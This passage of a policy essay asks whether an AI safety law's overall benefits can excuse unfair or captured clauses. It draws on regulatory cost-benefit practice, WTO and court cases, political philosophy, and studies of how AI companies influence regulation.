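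The part of the order that counts rules also rewards bundling. An agency that puts five new duties in one rule has to find ten rules to repeal, while an agency that issues them separately has to find fifty. Nou and Stiglitz predicted this effect for the two-for-one order, though they noted that an agency might later have to repeal its bundled rules to offset new ones. In 2017, OIRA warned agencies not to combine provisions with no logical connection. A Jotwell review of Nou and Stiglitz's article questions the idea of measuring regulation by the number of rules.

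Recent counts support that doubt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) reports that the administration's 2026 agenda contains 345 rules with yearly effects of at least $100 million, up from 243 in the spring 2025 agenda. The institute, which favors deregulation, explains that agencies often need a new rule to repeal an old one. The Transportation Department's own procedures now require officials to meet the ten-for-one requirement as well as weigh costs and benefits. A rule could therefore pass every test of its own merits and still be held up until ten others are removed.

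### When the total is good and most of the parts are not

In 2003, OMB added up the estimated effects of 107 major federal rules from the previous ten years. It put their yearly benefits at $146 billion to $230 billion and their yearly costs at $36 billion to $42 billion, so the benefits of the group were at least three times the costs. But most of the benefits that OMB could quantify came from a few EPA clean-air rules, so the total is almost no help in judging whether the other hundred or so were worth having.

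In *Do Federal Regulations Reduce Mortality?* (2000), Robert Hahn, Randall Lutter and W. Kip Viscusi estimated how 24 federal rules from the 1990s affected the number of deaths. More than half of the rules appeared to increase deaths, but the 24 together reduced them because a few rules saved a great many lives.

In this calculation, a safety rule can cause deaths because compliance costs leave people with less money, so they spend less on health care, safer cars and better housing. The three economists assumed that every $15 million of cost led to about one additional death. On that assumption, a hypothetical rule that cost $300 million a year would cause about 20 deaths a year. If it prevented 8, the net effect would be about 12 more deaths a year.

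Critics mainly attack the $15 million figure. Richer people live longer partly because illness makes people poorer, so the link between income and survival overstates how many lives a dollar of income saves. Compliance spending also becomes other people's income, such as the wages of workers who make the filters a factory buys. If the true figure were $50 million per death, the invented rule would cause 6 deaths and prevent 8. The number of rules that appear to cause more deaths than they prevent therefore depends heavily on this disputed figure. Counting only deaths also leaves out injuries and illnesses that people survive, so a rule that fails this test could still have a positive net benefit.

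OMB's ordinary dollar estimates show the same concentration of benefits, so the gap between the total and its parts does not depend on the exact figure. A good total does not justify the bad rules unless the good ones depended on them, and the same is true of the clauses of a bill.

### What courts ask of each measure

In 1992, the US federal appeals court in Atlanta required an agency to justify each measure in a package separately. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had usually set workplace exposure limits one substance at a time, but in 1989 it issued limits for 428 substances in a single rule. The court accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances together, but held that each limit needed its own supporting evidence. It struck down the whole rule because it found that OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the old limit left workers in enough danger and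 that the new one was achievable. Nou and Stiglitz report that OSHA was then unable to revise any of the individual limits, even after trying smaller groups.

The case shows the risks of both approaches. The agency used a package to avoid hundreds of separate inquiries, and lost the well-supported limits along with the weak ones. But the court demanded separate proof for every limit, which took so much work that workers went without most of the protection. The evidence for a group of similar chemicals may be better than the evidence for any one of them, and a court that insists on judging each chemical separately disregards some of that evidence.

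When one part of a rule is unlawful, courts sometimes leave the rest in force. They usually ask whether the agency would have issued the rest without the unlawful part, and then whether the rest could still work. These questions correspond to inseparability and interaction, the two defenses a sponsor can offer for a harmful clause. But courts ask them about a provision that is illegal, not one that merely does more harm than good.

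The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone further in accepting package reasoning. In 2007, its Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled on Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread. Retreads wear out sooner than new tyres, so importing them adds to piles of waste tyres, where mosquitoes carrying dengue breed and fires can release toxic smoke. The European Communities argued that the ban was unnecessary.

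Trade law permits a restriction that is necessary to protect life or health. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its goal, how much it contributes to that goal and how much it restricts trade. They then consider less restrictive alternatives. An alternative shows that the restriction is unnecessary only if the government could reasonably adopt the alternative and it would achieve the same level of protection.

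The Appellate Body recognized that some health and environmental problems need a comprehensive policy made up of interacting measures, and that it may be difficult in the short term to isolate what one measure contributes. Brazil could therefore rely on reasoning, supported by evidence, that its ban was likely to make a material contribution, without having to quantify the effect. The Europeans proposed better collection and disposal of waste tyres instead, but Brazil was already doing much of this. The Appellate Body treated these steps as complements to the ban and thought that replacing one part of the policy with another would weaken the whole.

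Brazil still lost the case. It had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. Brazilian companies had also obtained court orders that let them import used tyres for retreading. The panel that first heard the case excused the Mercosur exemption because few tyres had come in under it. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning and held that the discrimination was unjustifiable, however few tyres were involved, because the reasons for it had nothing to do with health. Brazil could use the rest of its policy to help justify the ban, but it had to justify the exemption separately.

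Australia won a similar dispute over tobacco. From December 2012, it required cigarettes to be sold in drab packets with larger health warnings and no logos, and it raised tobacco taxes over the following years. Several tobacco-exporting countries complained that the packaging rule restricted trade more than necessary. Smoking fell, but it was hard to tell how much the packets contributed because so much else had changed.

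In 2018, a WTO panel accepted evidence that plain packaging, as part of Australia's wider tobacco policy, had contributed to the decline in smoking. The complainants suggested raising the minimum age for buying tobacco, increasing taxes further, running better advertising campaigns or checking packet designs before sale instead. The panel held that they had not shown that any of these would do as much as plain packaging alongside Australia's other measures. The Appellate Body upheld the outcome in 2020, although it disagreed with part of the panel's reasoning about how far some alternatives would restrict trade.

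In both cases, the WTO judges assessed qualitatively whether the health policy would do worse without the measure, rather than applying the package test. A government could not defend a measure just by showing that its health policy as a whole did more good than harm. It could use the rest of the policy to explain how the measure worked and why the evidence could not isolate the measure's effect, but it still needed evidence that the measure added something.

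A sponsor of an AI safety law could make the same kind of case for audits, arguing that audits, fines and incident reports work together and that nobody can yet measure the effect of audits alone. This would be a good reply to a demand for a separate figure for audits, provided she could explain what the auditors would find and who would act on it. It would not help her defend a clause whose purpose had nothing to do with safety.

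### How the European Union assessed its AI rules

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published an impact assessment that compared whole policies: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk systems only, the same binding rules with voluntary codes for everyone else, and binding rules for all AI systems. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for everyone else. Its internal review board had rejected the first draft of the assessment and approved a revised one in March 2021.

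The assessment was closer to the best-feasible test than to the stand-alone test because it compared the chosen package with other packages as well as with doing nothing. But the Commission did not estimate how much safety each requirement would add. A supporting study did estimate the separate costs of five requirements, including human oversight, for a high-risk system costing €170,000. These ranged from about €2,800 for the rules on training data to about €10,700 for those on accuracy and robustness, and totalled about €29,000.

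The 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which was released the following year. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added these duties during negotiations that ended in December 2023, amid heavy lobbying. Developers must now document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

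These are the European duties most like those in the American frontier laws, and the 2021 assessment did not cover them. The EU's institutions had agreed in 2016 that Parliament and the Council would assess their own substantial amendments when they thought it appropriate and necessary, but neither published a formal impact assessment of the model duties. The Commission's figures are therefore not evidence that these duties are worth their cost. The lack of an assessment doesn't show that the duties are bad, and the legislators had good reason to respond to a technology that had changed since the proposal.

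In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that became law in 2026 and, among other things, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The Commission published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, reasoning that the changes were targeted and technical. The document focuses on savings to companies and public authorities.

Postponing a safety duty saves money but also delays the protection it would provide. The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and a duty that nobody knows how to meet may bring few benefits. Judging whether the delay was worthwhile would require comparing the savings with the protection lost in the meantime. The 2021 assessment is little help here because it contains no estimate of the protection each requirement would provide.

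## Whether a good total can excuse an unfair part

The small laboratory in the earlier example must pay for an outside audit even though its models could not help anybody make a weapon. If the owner asks why, an official can show her that the law's benefits exceed its costs, and perhaps also that the law works better with a uniform audit duty than with exceptions. She may accept all of this and still think the law treats her unfairly. The official's figures are totals for everyone, and she wants to know what justifies the burden to her.

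### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists arrived at one answer in the 1930s while working on a different problem. Lionel Robbins had argued that they had no scientific way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. If he was right, an economist could recommend only policies that left nobody worse off, and hardly any policies do that. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way around this, using the example of the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's nineteenth-century tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' incomes. The people who gained could have covered the landlords' losses and still been better off, so an economist could call repeal an improvement without comparing anybody's happiness. Kaldor thought that whether the government should actually compensate the landlords was a political question. John Hicks developed the idea in the same year,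 and it is now called the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. A policy meets it if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

Most cost-benefit analysis counts a law as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. For example, if a law brings the public $100 million and costs small laboratories $30 million, the public could pay the laboratories $30 million and keep $70 million.

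One objection is that the winners keep the whole 100. Amartya Sen turned this into a dilemma. If the winners do pay the losers, nobody loses, and the policy is clearly an improvement without the criterion. If they don't pay, the losers have little reason to care that they could have been paid. Adding up dollars also treats a million dollars the same whether it comes from a company with billions in revenue or from one that can no longer meet its payroll.

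Hicks replied in 1941 that if a community adopted every policy that met the criterion, and no others, almost everybody would very probably be better off after enough time. There was no guarantee that each person would gain, but people who lost from one policy would gain from others. This is also a package argument, with many years of policy as the package instead of one bill.

In an invented example, each new policy leaves one of two groups 3 better off and the other 2 worse off, for a net benefit of 1. A coin toss decides which group gains. After one policy, one group has lost. After 10 policies, the chance that a given group is worse off than when it started is 17 percent, and after 100 it is below 2 percent. By then each group is 50 ahead on average. People in this position have a good reason to accept their losses without compensation, particularly if paying it every time would be slow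 and expensive.

The argument that losses even out over many measures works only if each group has a similar chance of winning each time and the losers can still collect later gains. Households usually can, but a laboratory that closes because it can't afford an audit cannot, and neither can a would-be founder who never opened one.

There is also some evidence that losses do not even out. *The Effect of Regulation on Low-Income Households*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that these households bear a disproportionate share of the costs of regulation. It also cites "Director's law", the economist Aaron Director's claim that governments spend mainly to benefit the middle classes, using taxes that the poor and the rich pay in considerable part. The paper gives a reason to check whether poor households lose overall, but it can't show that they do, because it does not attempt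 a thorough review of who benefits from regulation.

### Rawls on putting up with unjust laws

The political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar position without relying on anybody's gains. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he argues that if a society's basic institutions are reasonably just, people must obey even its unjust laws, as long as those laws stay within certain limits.

His reason is that no constitution can guarantee just results, because legislatures have to vote and majorities make mistakes, sometimes out of ignorance and sometimes out of self-interest. Someone who supports a just constitution therefore has to put up with some of its bad results. Rawls also believes people have a duty of civility not to use the faults of their institutions too readily as an excuse for disobeying them.

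Rawls limits the duty to comply with unjust laws. Such a law must not impose too heavy a hardship in any particular case, and over the long run different groups should bear roughly equal shares of the injustice. He therefore doubts that permanent minorities who have suffered injustice for many years have the same duty to comply. Nobody has to accept the loss of basic liberties. In his extreme example, a legislature forbids the religion of a weak and defenseless minority, and Rawls says we could not expect the sect to keep to normal political opposition.

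An unnecessary audit is far less serious than that. If it costs a laboratory $200,000, the owner probably has to put up with it while she campaigns to change the law. Her complaint is much stronger if the audit closes the business. It is also stronger if her larger competitors have shaped every AI law for years and she has lost out each time.

Rawls is writing about people who must decide whether to obey an existing law, so he does not supply a general rule that good bills excuse bad clauses. A citizen's duty to obey an unfair clause does not give a legislator permission to vote for it, since the legislator, unlike the citizen, can propose an amendment. Simmons (2010) explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects* that Rawls has in mind constitutional democracies that mostly satisfy the principles of justice but still contain some serious injustices. People in such a society accept a fallible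 way of making laws, but this does not commit them to accepting a particular trade between clauses.

His limits are still useful to a legislator. If a clause is so harsh, or burdens the same people so regularly, that they might have no duty to obey it, she has a strong reason not to enact it.

Rawls also distinguishes natural duties, which apply to everyone, from obligations, which people acquire by voluntarily accepting the benefits of a just arrangement. Better-placed members of society are more likely to have obligations because they can take more advantage of the available opportunities. On this view, a company that helped write a fair safety law and profits from it is more tightly bound to it than a small laboratory that is merely subject to it. Rawls adds that consent to clearly unjust institutions, which he compares to extortion, creates no obligation. By a milder version of this reasoning,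 small firms' endorsement of a clause is poor evidence that it is fair if they endorse it because they fear something worse.

### Huemer and the lifeboat

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that Rawls and most other people grant governments far too much authority. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he asks whether a private person could permissibly do what a government does. His example is a man who catches vandals, locks them in his basement and then demands that his neighbors pay for the service. The neighbors would object even if crime had fallen. Huemer rejects the usual explanations of why a government may do these things when the man may not, including the social contract and democratic approval. He concludes that governments may use force only where a private person could do so in similar circumstances.

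This still permits some laws. Huemer describes a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail out water, which most of them refuse to do. He thinks someone with a gun may force them to bail, because the danger is grave and nothing gentler will work. But that person may use force only to save the boat and only while the danger lasts, not to impose whatever else he thinks worthwhile.

Every duty in an AI safety law ultimately relies on force. A company that ignores an audit duty faces a fine, and if it refuses to pay, the government can seize its property. Huemer's reasoning would probably let a government force a developer to take precautions against helping someone make a biological weapon, because a private person could use force to stop a neighbor from exposing the town to such a danger. The same reasoning would not permit the licence in the invented bill just because the bill also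 contained good duties.

Many philosophers reject the comparison between a legislature and a private person. A legislature acts through public rules that apply generally, voters can remove its members, and courts can hear complaints, none of which is true of the man with the basement. But even someone who thinks these differences give a legislature some authority can accept the narrower point about the lifeboat, that an emergency that justifies one use of force does not justify an unrelated one.

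Someone who justifies coercion act by act also doesn't have to accept the stand-alone test. Forcing a single passenger to bail water might achieve nothing if everyone else sat still, yet it seems permissible to force him along with the others. Similarly, a legislator who agrees with Huemer could support audits that are useless without fines, so long as she adopts both and together they prevent a serious harm. But she could not use the audits to justify a clause that the audits can work without.

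### One law at a time, or several together

Philosophers who write about public justification have argued about whether to judge laws one by one or as a set. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, starts from the principle that a coercive law needs a justification that holds for every member of the public, not just for most.

In one version of this theory, citizens may accept a law for different reasons, but a good reason against it can defeat it even if only one qualified citizen recognizes that reason. The theory usually counts only objections that survive a fair amount of reflection. Boettcher criticizes this version for its strong presumption against direct state coercion, and Kevin Vallier defended it in a 2016 reply. Their dispute concerns the justification of a single law, but if every law must separately satisfy everyone, few will pass.

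Gaus relaxes the requirement by comparing several possible laws on a subject with having no law on it. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) reproduces his example, in which four citizens consider proposals A, B, C and D. Betty and Doris think C is worse than no law, and Alf thinks the same of D. All four think A and B are better than no law, so A and B are "eligible", and the citizens can choose between them by voting or by another reasonable procedure. Betty prefers B, but if A wins the vote, she can't complain that it isn't justified to her, because she agrees it is better than no law.

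The result depends on what counts as one subject. Lister calls this the "zoom" problem and illustrates it with property rights and public spending on high culture. Suppose that all reasonable people prefer a system of property rights to none, but some reasonably object to paying for culture through taxes. If citizens consider the two policies separately, property rights pass and the cultural spending fails. If they consider them as one subject, the options are property rights with cultural spending, property rights without it, or neither. Even opponents of the spending prefer both policies to neither, so the spending becomes eligible and a majority may impose it, although nobody has changed their mind about either policy.

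The same thing can happen with an AI bill. Suppose the owner of a small laboratory, judging by her own standards, values a bill's safety duties at +6, because a disaster would harm her too, and its licensing clause at −4. She prefers the whole bill to no law, because its total value to her is +2. The licensing clause is therefore justified to her if a legislator considers the bill as a whole, but not if the legislator considers the clause separately.

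Let v(i, S) be the value of a set of measures S to person i, compared with no law. Judged as a set, the bill P passes only if v(i, P) > 0 for every person i. Judged with the rest of the bill held constant, a measure m passes only if v(i, P) > v(i, P minus m) for every i. These conditions resemble the package test and the with-and-without test, except that each person has a veto, so a large gain to one person cannot outweigh a small loss to another.

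Considering laws together can be legitimate. Gaus's approach allows egalitarians to argue that taxes and welfare payments belong to the system of property rights, since the law that taxes people also decides what they own. An egalitarian system and a libertarian one could then both be eligible. But Lister shows that grouping laws can also justify severe restrictions elsewhere. A ban on smoking in bars might fail as a separate law, but it becomes eligible if the choice is between strict smoking laws, mild ones and none at all, because having none would mean people smoking on airplanes. Almost any law passes if the alternative is having no state.

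Requiring a separate justification for each additional piece of coercion might prevent this, but that can also go wrong. Gaus discusses two people, Alf and Betty, who disagree about a mild law and a more coercive one. Suppose the mild law requires audits and the stricter one adds fines. Alf likes audits alone best and no law least. Betty likes audits with fines best and audits alone least, because she thinks audits alone cost money and change nothing. Audits alone fail because Betty would rather have no law, and adding fines fails because Alf prefers audits without them. They end up with no law, although both would rather have audits with fines.

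Gaus rejects the requirement because he thinks it confuses a law that is better than nothing with a law that is best. Lister answers that Alf can deny that anyone has justified the fines to him without claiming that his own version is best. But Lister also recognizes that the more finely people measure coercion, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator.

Lister argues that if each addition does not need its own justification, policies should at least be separated as far as is feasible, so that an unjustified policy cannot "piggy back" on a justified one. But separation can also go too far, because the coerciveness of a package may not be proportional to the number of policies in it. He expects reasonable people to disagree about how to group policies and how to measure coercion, and so about which laws are eligible. He therefore gives up the idea that public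 justification can set a threshold for a law's authority, and would instead apply public justification to the reasons officials rely on.

This approach seems more workable for a legislator, who no longer has to decide whether a bill contains one law or several. She can ask the sponsor what the licensing clause is for. Protecting one company's revenue is not a reason that the company's rivals could be expected to share. But a lobbyist will probably say that the clause is for safety, so someone still has to find out whether it would make anybody safer.

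### The injustices of captured safety rules

Capture adds to the unfairness that a package's overall benefits would have to justify. Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and that captured rules would probably produce various harms and injustices. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his article, such rules could entrench the leading firms, stifle competition and create unjust barriers that harm smaller developers and the public.

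When a company captures a safety law, the democratic problem is that it uses popular support for safety regulation to get something else. Metcalf observes that researchers, politicians and the general public all support such regulation, and the summary reports support of 62 to 79 percent in surveys. The design of the regulatory process matters as much as its goals, according to the summary.

Metcalf's stated goals are to argue for caution, explore these injustices and assess some proposed remedies. He doesn't set out to answer the package defense, and someone could accept his warning and still think that a partly captured law was worth passing. But he identifies a kind of unfairness that money cannot fully repair. The government can reimburse a small laboratory for an unnecessary audit, but that doesn't undo the fact that a company used its power to write a public law for private ends.

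### When the alternative is a catastrophe

The argument for judging a law as a package is strongest when the law might prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and that a bill reduces its yearly chance by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion a year. The bill also contains an unfair clause that costs small laboratories $40 million a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how large the disproportion can be, since the protection is worth 250 times what the clause costs. The laboratories' owners and employees are among the people the bill protects, and losing a business is not as bad as being killed. A legislator who let the bill fail because of this clause would struggle to justify her decision to the victims of a disaster it would have prevented.

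If her only options are this bill and no protection, the argument succeeds. Even Huemer, who thinks governments may rightly do very little, would let someone threaten innocent passengers to save the boat.

But a large benefit excuses an unfair clause only if the benefit depends on that clause. The $10 billion comes from the safety duties. If the legislature can pass them without the clause, the laboratories lose $40 million without adding any protection. The size of the catastrophe is a reason to have the duties, but it is a reason to have the clause only if someone shows that the duties depend on it.

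A defender may answer that nobody knows exactly what the protection needs. With $1 trillion at stake, the clause would make up for the $40 million if it lowered the yearly chance of disaster by only 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000. Probably nobody can rule that out, but nobody can rule out that it raises the chance by the same amount either. A licence that shuts out newcomers might shut out the company that would have invented a better safeguard, or leave the government dependent on two firms for advice. Because such a small change in either direction could decide whether the clause is justified, the legislator needs some evidence about which direction is more likely, and the size of the disaster doesn't provide it.

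The same caution applies to whole laws, because weak rules can backfire, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. So a frightening risk is not enough to show that every safety law is better than no law.

A further difficulty arises when the protection needs the clause only because a company will block the bill without it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The parents may well accept this argument, but the kidnapper can't use it to defend himself, because he is the one keeping the child from them unless they pay.

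Lobbying for a clause differs from kidnapping, and a company may sincerely believe that its clause is good policy, but the distinction between the parents and the kidnapper still applies. A legislator may be right to accept an unfair clause to secure protection, while the company that demanded the clause does not have that excuse. If a company says the country urgently needs a safety law but will fight the law unless it gets its clause, then the more convincing it is about the danger, the harder it is to explain why it would let the protection fail.

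### Conditions for an excuse

Excusing an unfair clause means that a legislator can vote for a bill containing it without doing wrong. The clause is still unfair, and the people who bear the burden still have a legitimate complaint. The arguments so far support four conditions for such an excuse.

The unfair clause must be inseparable from the protection, meaning that either it makes another measure work or the legislature can't pass the other measures without it. This follows from the lifeboat case and from the reply to the argument about catastrophe. When inseparability rests on somebody's threat to vote no, the legislator should test the threat by proposing the bill without the clause, or at least have good evidence about what would happen if she did.

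Even when a clause really is inseparable from the rest of a law, its burden must not be too severe, as Rawls requires. A more valuable law can excuse a heavier burden, so an audit that closes a few small laboratories might be tolerable in a law that prevents mass deaths but not in one that reduces minor errors. A law's value cannot excuse a burden on basic liberties, however. If a safety law would work only by forbidding researchers to criticize AI companies, the legislature should look for another safety law.

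One of the four conditions is that the same people must not keep losing. Hicks needs it because his promise of an eventual gain fails without it, and Rawls needs it because people accept majority rule on the understanding that its mistakes will not always fall on them. A legislator can check the other three conditions by studying the bill, but for this one she has to know who lost under earlier laws and who is likely to lose under the next.

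Finally, the legislature should compensate the losers where it can. If a law brings the public $100 million and costs small laboratories $30 million, the government could reimburse their audits and leave the public about $70 million better off, less the cost of running the scheme. It could also give small laboratories more time to comply. Compensation replaces Kaldor's hypothetical payment with an actual one and removes Sen's objection. If compensation would be cheap and the legislature refuses it, the burden was not necessary for safety. Sometimes compensation is impossible because nobody can identify the founders who gave up before they started, and sometimes it would cost more than the burden.

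Compensation can partly make up for repeated losses. Small developers have a much stronger claim to it if they lose every time than if losses even out over time, in which case paying for each loss is mostly wasted administration.

Not everyone will accept these conditions. Someone who cares only about total welfare needs only the first, except where severe or repeated losses affect the total. Huemer would ask for more. He permits force against innocent people only to prevent something much worse, and a package with modest benefits might meet all four conditions without preventing anything that serious. The conditions suit someone who believes both that a law's results matter a great deal and that the owner of the small laboratory has a claim of her own.

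### Why the same people may keep losing

Industry influence most threatens the condition that the same people must not keep losing. In the invented example of the two groups, a coin decided who won each policy. Suppose instead that one group has enough influence to win seven times in ten. Each policy still has a net benefit of 1, so 100 policies still bring a total of 100. But the influential group now gains 150 on average, and the other loses 50. The chance that the weaker group is worse off after 100 policies rises from less than 2 percent to about 98 percent. A cost-benefit analysis that reported only totals would not show this change, even if it covered all 100 policies.

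The contest between interest groups is likely to be unequal. According to Wansley (2019), the strongest groups are concentrated, wealthy "repeat players", most importantly associations of business firms. Small groups are easier to organize because each member has a large stake in the result. Wealthy groups can buy more influence. Repeat players learn how the process works, build relationships and can accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. A legislator who sees a large AI company give way on one bill can't conclude that the contest is even, because the concession may help the company with the next bill.

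AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture. This suggests that AI companies repeatedly try to influence regulation, but it does not show that the same groups lost each time. The articles all concern a few prominent events, and a case can fit a pattern of capture without changing the final rule.

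Losing can also make later losses more likely. If an entry barrier closes a small laboratory, it cannot oppose the next barrier, and founders who never got started have no trade association to represent them. Capture that weakens the rules instead harms members of the public, who face a greater risk of an accident. They are more numerous, but each has only a small stake in any one clause, which makes them hard to organize. Neither group can count on winning the next time, so a legislator should be slow to tell them that their losses will even out.

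## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

Economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the best-known explanation of why a small group can keep winning in a democracy. It compares voting with shopping. A traveler who prefers planes to trains buys a plane ticket, and people who never travel have no part in the choice. But when a legislature subsidizes airlines, everybody pays, and voters influence the decision only by electing representatives who also decide hundreds of other questions. Learning about any one question takes time and a single vote changes almost nothing, so when a policy hurts most people only slightly, it isn't worth their time to learn about it and fight it.

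Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing clause raises the price of AI services by $2 a year for each of 100 million households and brings two companies $75 million each. The households lose $200 million and the companies gain $150 million. A household has little reason to read the bill to save $2, but each company could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still gain $65 million.

Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He also explained why an industry might prefer rules to cash. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. If the government had paid refiners a subsidy instead, new refiners would have entered the business to share it. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of rivals. He cited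 the federal board that regulated airlines, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

Stigler's most striking evidence came from the weight limits that states were setting on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where the roads were better, which is what a conscientious highway department might choose. But he also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, for which trucks were weak competitors. Those last two patterns are hard to explain without political influence.

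Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, was less successful. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. An anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, which may surprise readers because the article has become so closely identified with capture.

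Stigler's reasoning applies both to AI rules that companies seek and to those they weaken. A licence that keeps out newcomers greatly benefits a few companies and slightly harms many others, so those companies seek it. They weaken audit duties by the same logic, since a few companies must pay heavily for the audits while many people each gain a little safety.

The losers from an entry barrier may also be well organized. Stigler expected an occupation to struggle to get a licensing law if its customers were a few large employers who could fight back. Investors in AI start-ups are few and rich, so they can oppose a barrier that ordinary customers would never notice. Small firms can do well in politics too. When the government divided the oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Exemptions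 for small developers in AI laws fit this pattern, so a legislator shouldn't assume that every bargain within the industry favors its biggest members.

### Allies with different reasons

In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed federal regulations. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives wanted to keep costly rules that applied to them.

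*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. Such a rule is hard to repeal because two different groups will defend it.

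The Baptists in this story are sincere and may be right, and they don't need any contact with the bootleggers. Both groups would have supported Sunday closing whether it saved thousands of lives or none, so their coalition is not evidence for or against the law.

The coalition between safety campaigners and AI companies is more informative about the form a rule takes. A Baptist who wants the bars closed would be just as happy with a law that also put bootleggers out of business, but a bootlegger needs a law that closes the bars and leaves him alone. A campaigner who wants outside checks on dangerous AI models gains nothing from a shortage of licensed checkers, but a company that has already booked one might. An observer who suspects that a company is acting as a bootlegger should look for details in the rule that help the company and that safety campaigners have no reason to want.

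### Shaping what officials know and worry about

Lobbying for a particular clause is only one way to influence a law. In an early study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy in the United States. The table lists the most common channels, with a short explanation of each and the number of interviews in which it came up.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
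|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and otherwise arguing for a position | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, jobs or access | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to admired people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

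The experts mainly feared that capture would leave AI with no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals. Most of these outcomes involve capture that weakens regulation.

Agenda-setting received 15 mentions and advocacy 13, but that doesn't mean agenda-setting is more effective, because the counts only show which channels the experts noticed. The interviews also took place before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws, so the experts were describing a country with almost no binding rules for frontier models.

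Agenda-setting is hard to observe because a company that succeeds at it may never have to ask for anything. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for it in six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. She searched for assumptions about AI that the participants shared, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power can work by shaping what people believe to be in their interest. Her method can show that senators and executives share assumptions, but not whether either group got them from the other.

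News coverage of AI has a similar problem. AI Accountability Lab cites a study of *New York Times* reporting on AI in which 67 percent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. Readers, including legislators, therefore get mostly the companies' view of AI. But reporters quote the companies partly because they build the models, and the figures are not evidence that the coverage changed any official's mind.

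Officials who want a second opinion often turn to universities. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for or received money from large technology companies. They criticize a well-known proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy because readers couldn't tell that some of its authors had conflicts of interest. They also warn that companies can demand more evidence to delay regulation, as other industries have done long after the public needed protection. A financial tie is a reason to check a researcher's conclusion, but it doesn't make the conclusion false, and AI companies also fund work that finds dangers in their own models.

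*Law Proofing the Future* explains that AI regulation is especially exposed to influence from the companies it governs because the technology changes quickly, the companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms control most of the resources. For example, an official who needs to know what a new model can do may have to rely on its developer for the answer.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

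Companies can also use their own safety work to influence the law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow an idea that the legal scholar Tim Wu applied to file-sharing programs, whose designers tried to write software that copyright law could not easily reach. Yew and Judge distinguish two uses of technology, avoidance and change. Avoidance means designing a product so that an existing law applies less or costs less to comply with. For example, a messaging company that encrypts messages so that even it can't read them protects its users, but it also doesn't have to hand those messages to the police or moderate them.

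AI companies can also try to shape laws that don't exist yet. In 2023, OpenAI described methods for evaluating the risks of AI models as "nascent" and urged governments to help improve them. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the newness of this science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Both companies had voluntary policies to add safeguards if an evaluation showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Yew and Judge object that companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support binding law. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters set small, controlled fires to stop a large one.

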